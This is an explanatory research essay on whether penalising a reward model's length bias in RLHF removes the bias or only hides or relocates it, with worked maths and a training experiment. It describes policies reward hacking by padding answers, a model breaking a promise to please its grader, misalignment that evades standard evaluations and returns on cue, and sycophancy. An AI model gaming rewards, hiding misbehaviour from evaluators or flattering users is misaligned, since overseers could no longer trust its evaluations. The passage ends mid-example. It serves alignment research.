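# Does correcting a flawed reward remove the learned preference or only hide it?

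## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict those comparisons. The language model in training, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model learns from examples and has no definition of quality, it can learn to reward the wrong features. A common error is to score a padded answer higher than a concise one with the same content. A developer who notices this can subtract points for length, and the scores on the developer's test answers then look right. Those scores don't settle whether the preference for padding is gone or survives where the developer did not check, and that question is still open.

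One documented flaw is a reward for padding. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in three settings that most of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF normally brings. After testing a range of countermeasures, they traced the bias mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the comparison data.

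### From comparisons to a policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one, and train a reward model on the results. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. Training fits that number to the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

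P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If a padded answer scores 6.0 and a concise one 5.5, the formula predicts that a person would choose the padded answer about 62% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged.

The comparisons record which answer won but not why. If longer answers won because they had more content, a reward for content and a reward for length both fit the data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more comparisons does not by itself resolve this, because many reward functions explain the same choices equally well.

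In the third step, the policy trains against the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Developers usually add a term that keeps the policy near its starting point. The ideal policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of that term, so small biases in the reward grow. With β at 0.1, a half-point bonus for padding multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the concise one by roughly 150. Padding answers to raise the score is an example of reward hacking, which means raising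 the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Training on mathematics and code now relies mostly on rewards that a program can compute by checking whether the result is correct or the tests pass. Baldo and colleagues argue that reward models remain valuable for open-ended work like counselling and fiction, where no program can check quality and nobody can write down everything that makes the work good.

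The developer then corrects for length by subtracting 0.4 points per hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). If the padded answer has 400 tokens and the concise one has 150, the padded answer drops from 6.0 to 4.4 and the concise one from 5.5 to 4.9. This reverses their order, so the policy is now rewarded for being brief, but the reward model still outputs 6.0 and 5.5.

### What "the underlying preference" can mean

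A learned preference is a stable tendency, acquired in training, to score or choose one kind of response over another. In the padding case, we can look for this preference in three places, and a correction can succeed in one but fail in another.

The reward function as a whole means the scores it gives on every input, including inputs that nobody tested. Developers check a correction on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. After optimisation, the policy produces its own responses, called the policy-induced distribution, which can be quite different. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates how scores vary with length across a pool of answers and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between length and score across the pool fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But choosing the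 best answer to a prompt means comparing answers to that same prompt. In those comparisons, the four strongest of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers.

The phrase can also refer to the internal features that produce the scores. A network computes its score from activations, which are lists of numbers that change with the input, and a feature such as length can correspond to a direction in activation space. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents a reward model designed so that each score can be traced to a small number of such features. In this sense, the preference for padding is whatever part of the computation lets length influence the score, and subtracting points afterwards does not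 change that part.

Retraining may change a learned preference without removing it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on mathematics answers of different lengths. An older model favoured verbose answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised verbose answers, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Length therefore still affected the newer models' scores, but in the opposite direction. Because the study compared different networks rather than one network before and after curation, it cannot show what curation changed inside any of them.

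Finally, the preference can be in the policy itself. Lambert notes that users often get the model produced at the end of reinforcement learning. That policy runs without the reward model and its tendencies are in its own weights, so repairing the reward model afterwards does not change them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. One of the company's reward signals had favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it still had the habit.

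### Whether the policy pursues reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a trained policy need not want a high score, so correcting the score might not correct what the policy wants. On Turner's account, reward is a number that training uses to strengthen some computations and weaken others. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a can will develop stronger routines for recognising and lifting trash, and it does not have to think about reward to do so. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

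Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward on the training tasks, including doing the task. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce animals that pursue fitness as such. If this is right, a policy trained on length-biased scores has learned a habit of padding, and that habit does not depend on the policy seeking high scores from a reward model.

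Turner acknowledged that the analysis did not cover agents that begin as pretrained language models. These have a head start because they have already been trained on text about rewards and graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far such a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with the roles reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

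The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the model became more sensitive to the grader during training.

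This does not overturn Turner's claim about valuing reward for its own sake, because the measure counts any policy that acts on beliefs about its grader, including one that seeks approval as a means to something else. But this does complicate the idea that a policy carries only habits. A policy might pad its answers because training strengthened padding, or because it has learned that graders like long answers. In the second case, further training could change the policy's beliefs about graders without changing its preferences, a possibility that Højmark and colleagues raise. The corrected behaviour might then not carry over to settings unlike those used for the correction.

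### Removal, concealment and relocation

A correction removes a learned preference when the preference no longer affects scores or choices on any input, including inputs the correction never covered. Nobody can test every input, so evidence of removal is always partial. The nearest example of removal comes from Fein and colleagues, who found a direction in the reward models' activations that separates verbose correct answers from concise ones, and deleted it before the network computed its score. The gap in accuracy between long and short correct answers narrowed, accuracy on the short ones held up, and the effect carried over to data unlike the examples used to find the direction.

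Concealment means that the preference does not appear in the evaluator's tests but still affects scores or choices elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced it in a policy. They first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without warning the user, which is known to cause misbehaviour on questions unrelated to code. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Conditional misalignment is the paper's term for misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains cues resembling the training data.

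The second round of training consisted of general conversation and improved behaviour there. The standard questions also resembled general conversation, so an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the preference was gone. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Here, "concealment" means only this pattern of behaviour. Whether a preference can be hidden in some other sense is a separate question.

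In relocation, the flaw the developer targeted shrinks, and the policy exploits a different one instead. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with the kind of length penalty described above. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the policy made more errors on open-ended factual questions.

Two of these labels can apply to the same correction. In the length-penalty case, the policy pads its answers less but becomes overconfident instead, which is relocation. It is also concealment, because the reward model keeps its full preference for length, and the old bias returns if anyone later uses the model without the penalty, for instance to select training data. A claim that a correction "removed the bias" therefore means little unless it specifies whether the bias was in the scores, the internal features or the policy. Reversing a preference does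 not count as removal, since a reward model that marks down long answers is still scoring length.

### The corrections in use

For reward models, *BiasReducer* (2026) distinguishes methods that retrain the model from methods that edit it. Retraining can be expensive and often needs a lot of new data. Editing avoids that cost but usually requires the developer to name the bias in advance. Developers also correct the score from outside and work on the policy directly, which gives six kinds in all:

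- Penalty on the score: the developer subtracts points for a measurable feature such as length.
- Retraining: developers train the reward model on new comparisons aimed at the flaw, as *RewardExplainer* (2026) does by writing the flaw into the rejected answers.
- Internal edit: developers cancel a feature's direction in the reward model's activations or in the layer that computes the score.
- Instruction: the developer adds a line to the prompt, as OpenAI did to suppress goblins when GPT-5.5 ran in its coding tool, Codex.
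- Penalty during policy training: a second language model looks for exploits in the policy's latest answers and writes new penalties as they appear, the approach of Baldo and colleagues.
- Further training on good examples: developers train the policy again on responses without the flaw, as Dubiński and colleagues did with conversation data.

Correcting a reward through score penalties, retraining or internal edits affects a policy's behavior only if developers then train a policy against the corrected reward. Penalties during policy training and further training on good examples both change the policy's weights. An instruction changes no weights, so any tendency it suppresses is still there when someone deletes the instruction.

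## Why scores on a fixed test set cannot settle it

The responses in an audit can differ from those a policy writes. This difference matters because the comparison data don't determine a score for every possible response, and training gives significant weight to rare ones.

### What comparisons leave open

Many rewards can fit the same comparisons. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) judge this ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data would lead to the same result in the intended use.

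One kind of ambiguity passes that test. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change them. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. This is because a policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it is given.

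Responses that nobody compared are a bigger problem. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average mismatch between predicted and actual preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores can reproduce people's preferences, training on unlimited data recovers the right preference for every pair that appears. A pair that never appears has no weight, so the data do not directly correct a wrong prediction about it.

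If people compared A with B and B with C, the two score gaps together determine the gap between A and C, even if nobody compared those two directly. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed set of responses. The data determine all the scores, up to one shared constant, if a chain of recorded wins leads from every response to every other. The network also scores responses outside the chain, but those scores depend on how it generalises from similar text, and therefore on its design and earlier training as well as on the comparisons.

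Changing the setting can make this worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for several kinds of data, a learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in the new environment than in the old one. Their proof relies on a reward that depends on what happens after each action, so it does not apply directly to a single answer to a single prompt.

The data may also show which of two responses is better without showing by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that wins 60% of the time is about 0.4 points ahead, and one that wins 95% of the time is about 2.9 points ahead. Judges who never make mistakes would choose the better response every time in both cases, so their choices would reveal only the order. Noisy judgements can therefore carry more information than perfect ones, though Skalse and colleagues stress that this is true only if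 the noise has exactly the assumed form.

Finally, people's choices depend on what they notice. Some may pick a padded answer because they value thoroughness, and others because they skim and default to the longer text. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate the effect of reward from the effects of attention and defaults. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind would not resolve this.

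### From a reward to a policy and back

The usual training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy. The reference is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. Rafailov and colleagues restate the known solution:

policy(y|x) = reference(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

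Here x is the prompt, y is a response and R is its reward. The first term, reference(y|x), is the probability that the reference policy would write y. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The second term, exp(R/β), amplifies small biases in the reward, and a smaller β amplifies them more. Z(x) is the product of these two terms summed over all possible responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

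Because of Z, changing one response's reward changes the probability of every other response. If a developer lowers one response's reward, Z shrinks and every other response becomes more likely. The formula describes an ideal endpoint, which real training may not reach.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

R(x,y) = β log [policy(y|x) / reference(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

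The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is one of the harmless shifts. Anyone who can compute both probabilities can therefore recover the reward for which the policy is ideal, up to that shift. This reward is called the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues used the relationship to train policies directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The implicit reward measures what training changed. If the reference policy already padded its answers and training did not change that habit, the implicit reward for padding would be zero, but the trained policy would still pad.

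### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses and β is 0.5. The test set contains three of them, A, B and C. The reward model scores the padded answer B above the concise answer A, so the developer subtracts 1.5 points from B's score. The table shows the ideal policy before and after this patch.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward before | Reward after | Share of outputs before | Share of outputs after |
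|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 0.40 | 2 | 2 | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| B: padded, correct | 0.40 | 3 | 1.5 | 75.3% | 13.2% |
| C: short, wrong | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| D: padded, wrong, in a form the length check misses | 0.01 | 4 | 4 | 13.9% | 48.8% |

The patched reward ranks the test set perfectly: A, then B, then C. But nearly half of the policy's outputs are now D.

Among the products that add up to Z, D's is 0.01 × e^8, or 29.8, and A's is 0.40 × e^4, or 21.8. So D was already more likely than A before the patch, even though it started out one-fortieth as likely. B's product made up most of the total, 161.4 out of 214.4. The patch cuts B's product to 8.0 and the total to 61.1, which makes every other response 3.5 times as likely.

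A length check on the new outputs would show that padding had fallen from 75.3% to 13.2%, but counting D, it actually falls from 89.2% to 62.0%. Correct answers drop from 85.4% of outputs to 48.9%.

Suppose that the true values of the four responses are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. Even an evaluator who knew these values would find no error in the patched reward anywhere on the test set. Yet the average true value of the policy's outputs falls from 1.34 to 0.94. The reference policy averaged 1.59 before any of this training.

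The result depends heavily on how rare D was at the start. If D's reference probability is one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, and C's is higher by the same amount, the same patch raises the average true value from 1.55 to 1.81 and leaves D at 0.9% of outputs. The reward, the patch and the test results are identical in both versions, so the developer could not tell from them whether the patch would help or harm.

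The implicit reward computed from the first patched policy is −0.06 for A, −0.56 for B, −1.06 for C and 1.94 for D. Each value is the patched reward minus β log Z, which is 2.06. This calculation reveals D's high score only if someone thinks to evaluate D. It also recovers the patched reward, not the reward model's own output, so it does not show that the reward model itself still scores B at 3.

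### Small errors and large losses

In the first version of the example, the patched reward is wrong only about D, by 4 points. The error averages 0.04 over the reference policy's responses and 1.95 over the trained policy's responses.

Regret is the gap between the true value a policy achieves and the best it could have achieved. As Lamparth and colleagues report, Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a small expected error in the reward model does not in general guarantee low regret. Even with the KL term, regret can be high despite a small expected error when the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely writes, as happens with D.

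Selection without training has the same weakness. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If each response has a 1% chance of being D, 64 draws include D about 47% of the time, and D is then always selected. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper bound on the regret of best-of-N that grows with the reward model's largest error. The example shows how one large error on a rare response can cause such regret, though the upper bound does not prove that it will occur.

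Reward-model benchmarks mostly measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs the model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can teach a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that policy is likely to write. The same reward model may separate another policy's responses well and teach that policy quickly. This result concerns training speed rather than regret, but it also means that a reward model's accuracy cannot predict the outcome without information about the policy.

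In experiments reported in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, tended to produce worse policies. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training data predicted policy quality considerably better. Lamparth and colleagues also cite work by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which the reward model with the best score on the original RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

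### A correction that passes its own test

These results all take a reward as given, but Lamparth and colleagues analyse the act of correcting one. They describe each response by measurable features, such as length, expressed confidence and flattery, and find the linear combination of these features that best fits the reward model's scores on the audit distribution. The coefficients are the reward's linear reliance on the features. For example, a linear reliance on length of 0.4 points per hundred tokens means that the fitted score rises by 0.4 points when a response is a hundred tokens longer and its other features are unchanged.

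The simplest correction subtracts the fitted contribution of the unwanted feature:

corrected reward = R − g × length

where g is the coefficient for length. If the developer repeats the fit on the same audit distribution, the coefficient for length will be exactly zero and the others will be unchanged. This is a property of least-squares fitting, and it holds however the reward model actually uses length. The correction therefore cannot fail this particular test, and passing it is not evidence that the correction will work elsewhere. On other responses, the same fit may give a different coefficient.

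Another weakness of the basic version is that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can change the coefficient without changing the ideal policy. The coefficient therefore partly reflects differences between prompts, such as hard questions attracting longer answers, that don't matter when a policy chooses among answers to one prompt. This helps explain how the published length correction could bring the pooled correlation close to zero and still leave strong length preferences within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues' version, which first subtracts each prompt's average, avoids this problem but still depends on the choice of audit distribution.

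They classify the outcome of a correction by comparing two ideal policies, one for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. The class depends on whether the average true reward changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if, on the audit distribution, the expected true reward does not depend on it given the prompt and the other features.

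| Average true reward | Other spurious features stay put | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The paper's example of harmful substitution is the length penalty that made a policy overconfident. The paper uses a separate label for corrections whose class changes with the audit distribution, for instance when a developer fits the correction to a language model's judgements instead of people's.

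None of these classes is defined by the targeted feature. A length correction counts as a success if true reward rises and no other spurious feature changes, even if the policy still pads some of its answers. A success therefore does not show that the correction removed the preference for length.

### Why the audit cannot tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution can reliably separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with the true reward and any combination of these. It holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every audited response.

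The proof constructs four situations in which the audit is identical but the outcome differs. Each response consists of three numbers, called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction deletes length from the sum. On the audit distribution, the three numbers are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. All of this is the same in the four situations, so every possible audit score is too.

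Only the reference policy differs. The features of its responses also follow bell curves, but length may be correlated with confidence or quality. With a linear reward, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's correlations and shifts its averages. A reward for length raises the average of any feature positively correlated with length and lowers the average of any feature negatively correlated with it. Deleting length from the reward reverses those effects, so the average of each other feature changes by minus its correlation with length, divided by β.

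| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | slightly above 0 | −0.5/β | slightly below 0 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

In the first row, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be worse, so the reward for length was lowering quality and deleting it helps. In the last row, longer answers tend to be better, and deleting the reward for length does harm. (The full proof also limits the three numbers to a large finite range, so that rewards stay bounded.)

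The third row is an odd case of substitution because confidence falls, but the definition counts a shift in either direction. The theorem does not depend on the fall. If length and confidence were negatively correlated instead, confidence would rise and the rest of the proof would still work. But a policy can meet the definition of substitution without having found something new to exploit.

The theorem proves that such situations exist, not that they are common. It also applies only when the audit distribution differs from the distribution of the reference policy's responses, as is normal for benchmarks. A developer who audits the reference policy's responses and knows β can weight each one by exp(R/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this method but warn that it becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the reference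 policy rarely produces. In the four-response example, a sample of 100 reference responses has a 37% chance of containing no D, in which case the estimate would miss almost half of what the trained policy produces.

Rankings also omit the scale of the scores, which affects training even when the reference policy is fixed. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the example, halving the patched scores reduces D from 48.8% of outputs to 9.4%. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores too, so a ranking benchmark cannot show whether a policy changed because the reward stopped favouring the feature or because the optimisation became weaker or stronger.

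### What would be enough

By the companion theorem, an evaluator can always identify the correct class given the responses of both ideal policies, the true reward of each response, and measurements of every spurious feature on the list.

The proof is short because the classes depend only on the change in average true reward and the changes in the average features. The evaluator can calculate all of these from the two sets of responses and look up the result in the table of outcomes. The theorem nearly restates the definitions, but it specifies what a developer must measure to support a claim of success. Best-of-N sampling or a short training run can approximate the two sets.

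It also applies to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, because it needs only the policies before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove the insufficiency theorem for these methods only when the correction is applied to the implicit reward and the benchmark ignores prompt-by-prompt shifts. They expect the same conclusion for methods that change the training objective or data, but do not prove it.

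Developers rarely collect this evidence. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported everything needed to establish success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although in two of these the fall appeared only when the survey team re-tested the method. Another twelve reported better policies but did not report enough about other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the policy's true reward changed. Some of these corrections may well have succeeded despite the missing evidence.

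Even the full set of measurements would leave much unresolved, because evaluators can't measure the true reward for open-ended work directly. They have to use a stand-in, such as factual accuracy or another model's ratings, and that model may share the reward model's flaws.

The guarantee also covers only the features on the list. In the first version of the four-response example, an evaluator who tracked D's form of padding would see it rise sharply and diagnose substitution, while one who did not might see only a fall in true reward and diagnose overcorrection. The second evaluator would naturally reduce the penalty on B, but in this example any penalty on B lowers the average true value.

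The classification uses only the average of each feature. If a policy starts padding its answers to easy questions and shortening its answers to hard ones, its average length may not change. With a finite sample, a finding of "no change" means only that any change was too small to distinguish from noise.

Both theorems also treat a reward only as a set of scores, one for each prompt-response pair. They therefore classify two reward models with the same scores the same way, even if one no longer uses length at all and the other still computes the old, biased score and then subtracts a penalty.

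## A length penalty that produced overconfidence

Subtracting a penalty from the score does not change the reward model, so any change must appear in the policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with and without a length penalty and measured other properties as well as length.

### The training run

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, stayed fixed throughout. Training ran for 600 steps on general instructions with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the group-based algorithm described earlier, with four answers per prompt. The reward was:

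reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

The team set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and trained four policies at each value, using different random seeds. At λ = 8, an answer 100 tokens longer than another gets a higher total reward only if the reward model scores it more than 8 points higher.

They then gave each policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the policy wrote its own answer and the probability that the answer was right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

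| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
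| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points at λ = 0 to 43 at λ = 8. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points and rising confidence for the other 4. The wide interval for the penalised policy's accuracy suggests that the four seeds gave quite different results.

The damage is clear only at the stronger penalty, λ = 8, which made answers shorter than they were before training. At λ = 4, the penalty roughly cancelled the growth that training otherwise caused, so answers stayed about the same length. Accuracy and confidence moved in the wrong direction at λ = 4, but by amounts that could be noise. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to having only four seeds. It may also be that a mild penalty does little harm and that λ = 8 shortened answers too much.

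### What the unpenalised runs rule out

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even without a length penalty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training against a reward model made stated confidence a worse guide to accuracy. In a synthetic experiment in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), standard GRPO produced an average gap of 0.239 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.002 when GRPO did not divide by the spread of rewards in each group. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) also reports that GRPO raised accuracy while making a model more confident in its wrong answers.

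Lamparth and colleagues could distinguish the penalty's influence from these effects because they also trained policies with λ = 0. Those policies had the same algorithm, reward model and number of steps, but their confidence, AUROC and trivia accuracy stayed close to the starting values. The penalty therefore caused the change, though the comparison does not show how. The comparison also does not show that unpenalised training is safe in general, since 600 steps is a short run.

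### How a length penalty discourages hedging

Hedging makes an answer longer, and at λ = 8 a 20-token qualification lowers the reward by 1.6 points. Models also tend to write more when they are unsure, as *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found in all four models it tested. A length penalty may therefore deduct the most from the answers that most need a caveat.

Reward models often favour confidence as well. Leng and colleagues appended a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when the answer was bad. Fein and colleagues found that a bias towards overconfidence persists in recent reward models. If a reward model favours both length and confidence, a hedge loses points for sounding unsure but regains some for being longer, and a length penalty takes away that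 gain.

This explains why prose might become more assertive, but the trivia test measured the probabilities the policy stated, and "0.95" takes no more tokens than "0.60". The policy would have to generalize from sounding sure in its training answers to stating higher probabilities. Lamparth and colleagues expect that the reward model gives this policy's answers higher scores when they express more confidence at the same length, but they did not test this. They propose the test as a way to confirm their explanation.

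### Whether shorter answers simply carry less knowledge

The penalised policy may have encoded just as much knowledge but left more of it out of its answers. A longer answer has more room to work towards a fact or to mention the right name along the way, so the loss of accuracy may be an ordinary effect of shorter answers.

The format of the trivia test counts against this. Lamparth and colleagues asked for a guess "as short as possible; not a complete sentence" and a probability, using a prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). A policy that follows this instruction writes a few words whatever the value of λ. The drop from 204 to 170 tokens was on general instructions, where answers can be several paragraphs long.

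The confidence results are also hard to explain by brevity alone. As accuracy fell, the policy's stated probabilities rose slightly and became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A policy that was only leaving things out could have lowered its stated probabilities as it became less accurate.

The steady MMLU score shows only that the policy could still pick the right option from a list. Recalling an answer without a list is harder, and training could damage recall while leaving recognition intact. The study also does not report how long the trivia answers were. If the unpenalised policies often ignored the instruction and reasoned before answering, while the penalised ones did not, brevity could still explain part of the loss. Comparing the answer lengths would be a simple check. A stronger check would be to prompt the λ = 8 policy to reason at length before answering and see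 whether its accuracy recovers.

The penalty may also have outweighed the reward for being right. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that GRPO can penalize a correct answer that is longer than average, because it compares answers within a group. Training would then directly discourage some correct answers, whether or not the reward model favours confidence. The λ = 0 runs cannot rule this out, because this effect also comes from the penalty.

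### What happened to the preference for length

The reward model kept its learned preference for longer answers, since its weights never changed. The policy did give shorter answers on new prompts from the training dataset, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether padding returns on other kinds of prompt. We therefore can't tell from this run whether the policy lost its tendency to pad or only stopped showing it on prompts from that dataset.

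Relocation is still the best description of the λ = 8 result, but it assumes that the policy exploited a second flaw, and nobody measured whether the extra confidence raised its score. It also assumes that trivia accuracy is the true reward. If MMLU were the true reward instead, confidence would still have risen, but the true reward would not have fallen. The study did not measure the quality of the policy's answers to general instructions, the task it was trained on.

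Other work makes relocation more plausible. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who audited the same reward model. Of the 17 features they tested, the model rewarded 10 that a stronger language model judged to be faults, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations. A policy therefore had many other flaws to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three other models. Those policies still got worse late in training by refusing too many requests, although they did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

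### The link between length and sycophancy

The training run showed no clear trend in sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user), another flaw that a length penalty might increase. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policies abandoned it 58%, 65% and 60% of the time at λ = 0, 4 and 8, compared with 65% before training.

Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). A length penalty could therefore favour flattery in this setting, perhaps because criticism takes longer to explain.

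The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. The same models also gave a separate verdict on each post, and those verdicts had no reliable link with response length. By contrast, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy showed more of both. If that pattern holds, penalising length might reduce flattery.

### A calibration that passed its own check

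A fixed penalty requires the developer to guess how much to subtract. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the published correction from the opening section, instead estimates how score changes with length across a pool of answers and subtracts that trend. It assumes that true quality does not depend on length on average, so any trend in the pool is bias. Across 33 reward models, this cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.293 to 0.023. Policies trained on preferences chosen with the corrected scores also had length-adjusted win rates roughly 7 to 9.5 percentage points higher than policies trained with the original scores.

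In the re-test by Lamparth and colleagues, a small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and each of the five reward models picked its favourite. The fall in the pooled AlpacaEval correlation, from 0.316 to 0.037, hid very different changes among answers to the same prompt:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K (mathematics), before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
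| DeBERTa (older model) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

The correction worked as intended only for the oldest model, which started with the strongest bias. An invented example shows how the pooled figure can improve while the others get worse. Suppose one prompt asks for a brief explanation and another for a detailed one, and the reward model happens to give higher scores to all answers to the second.

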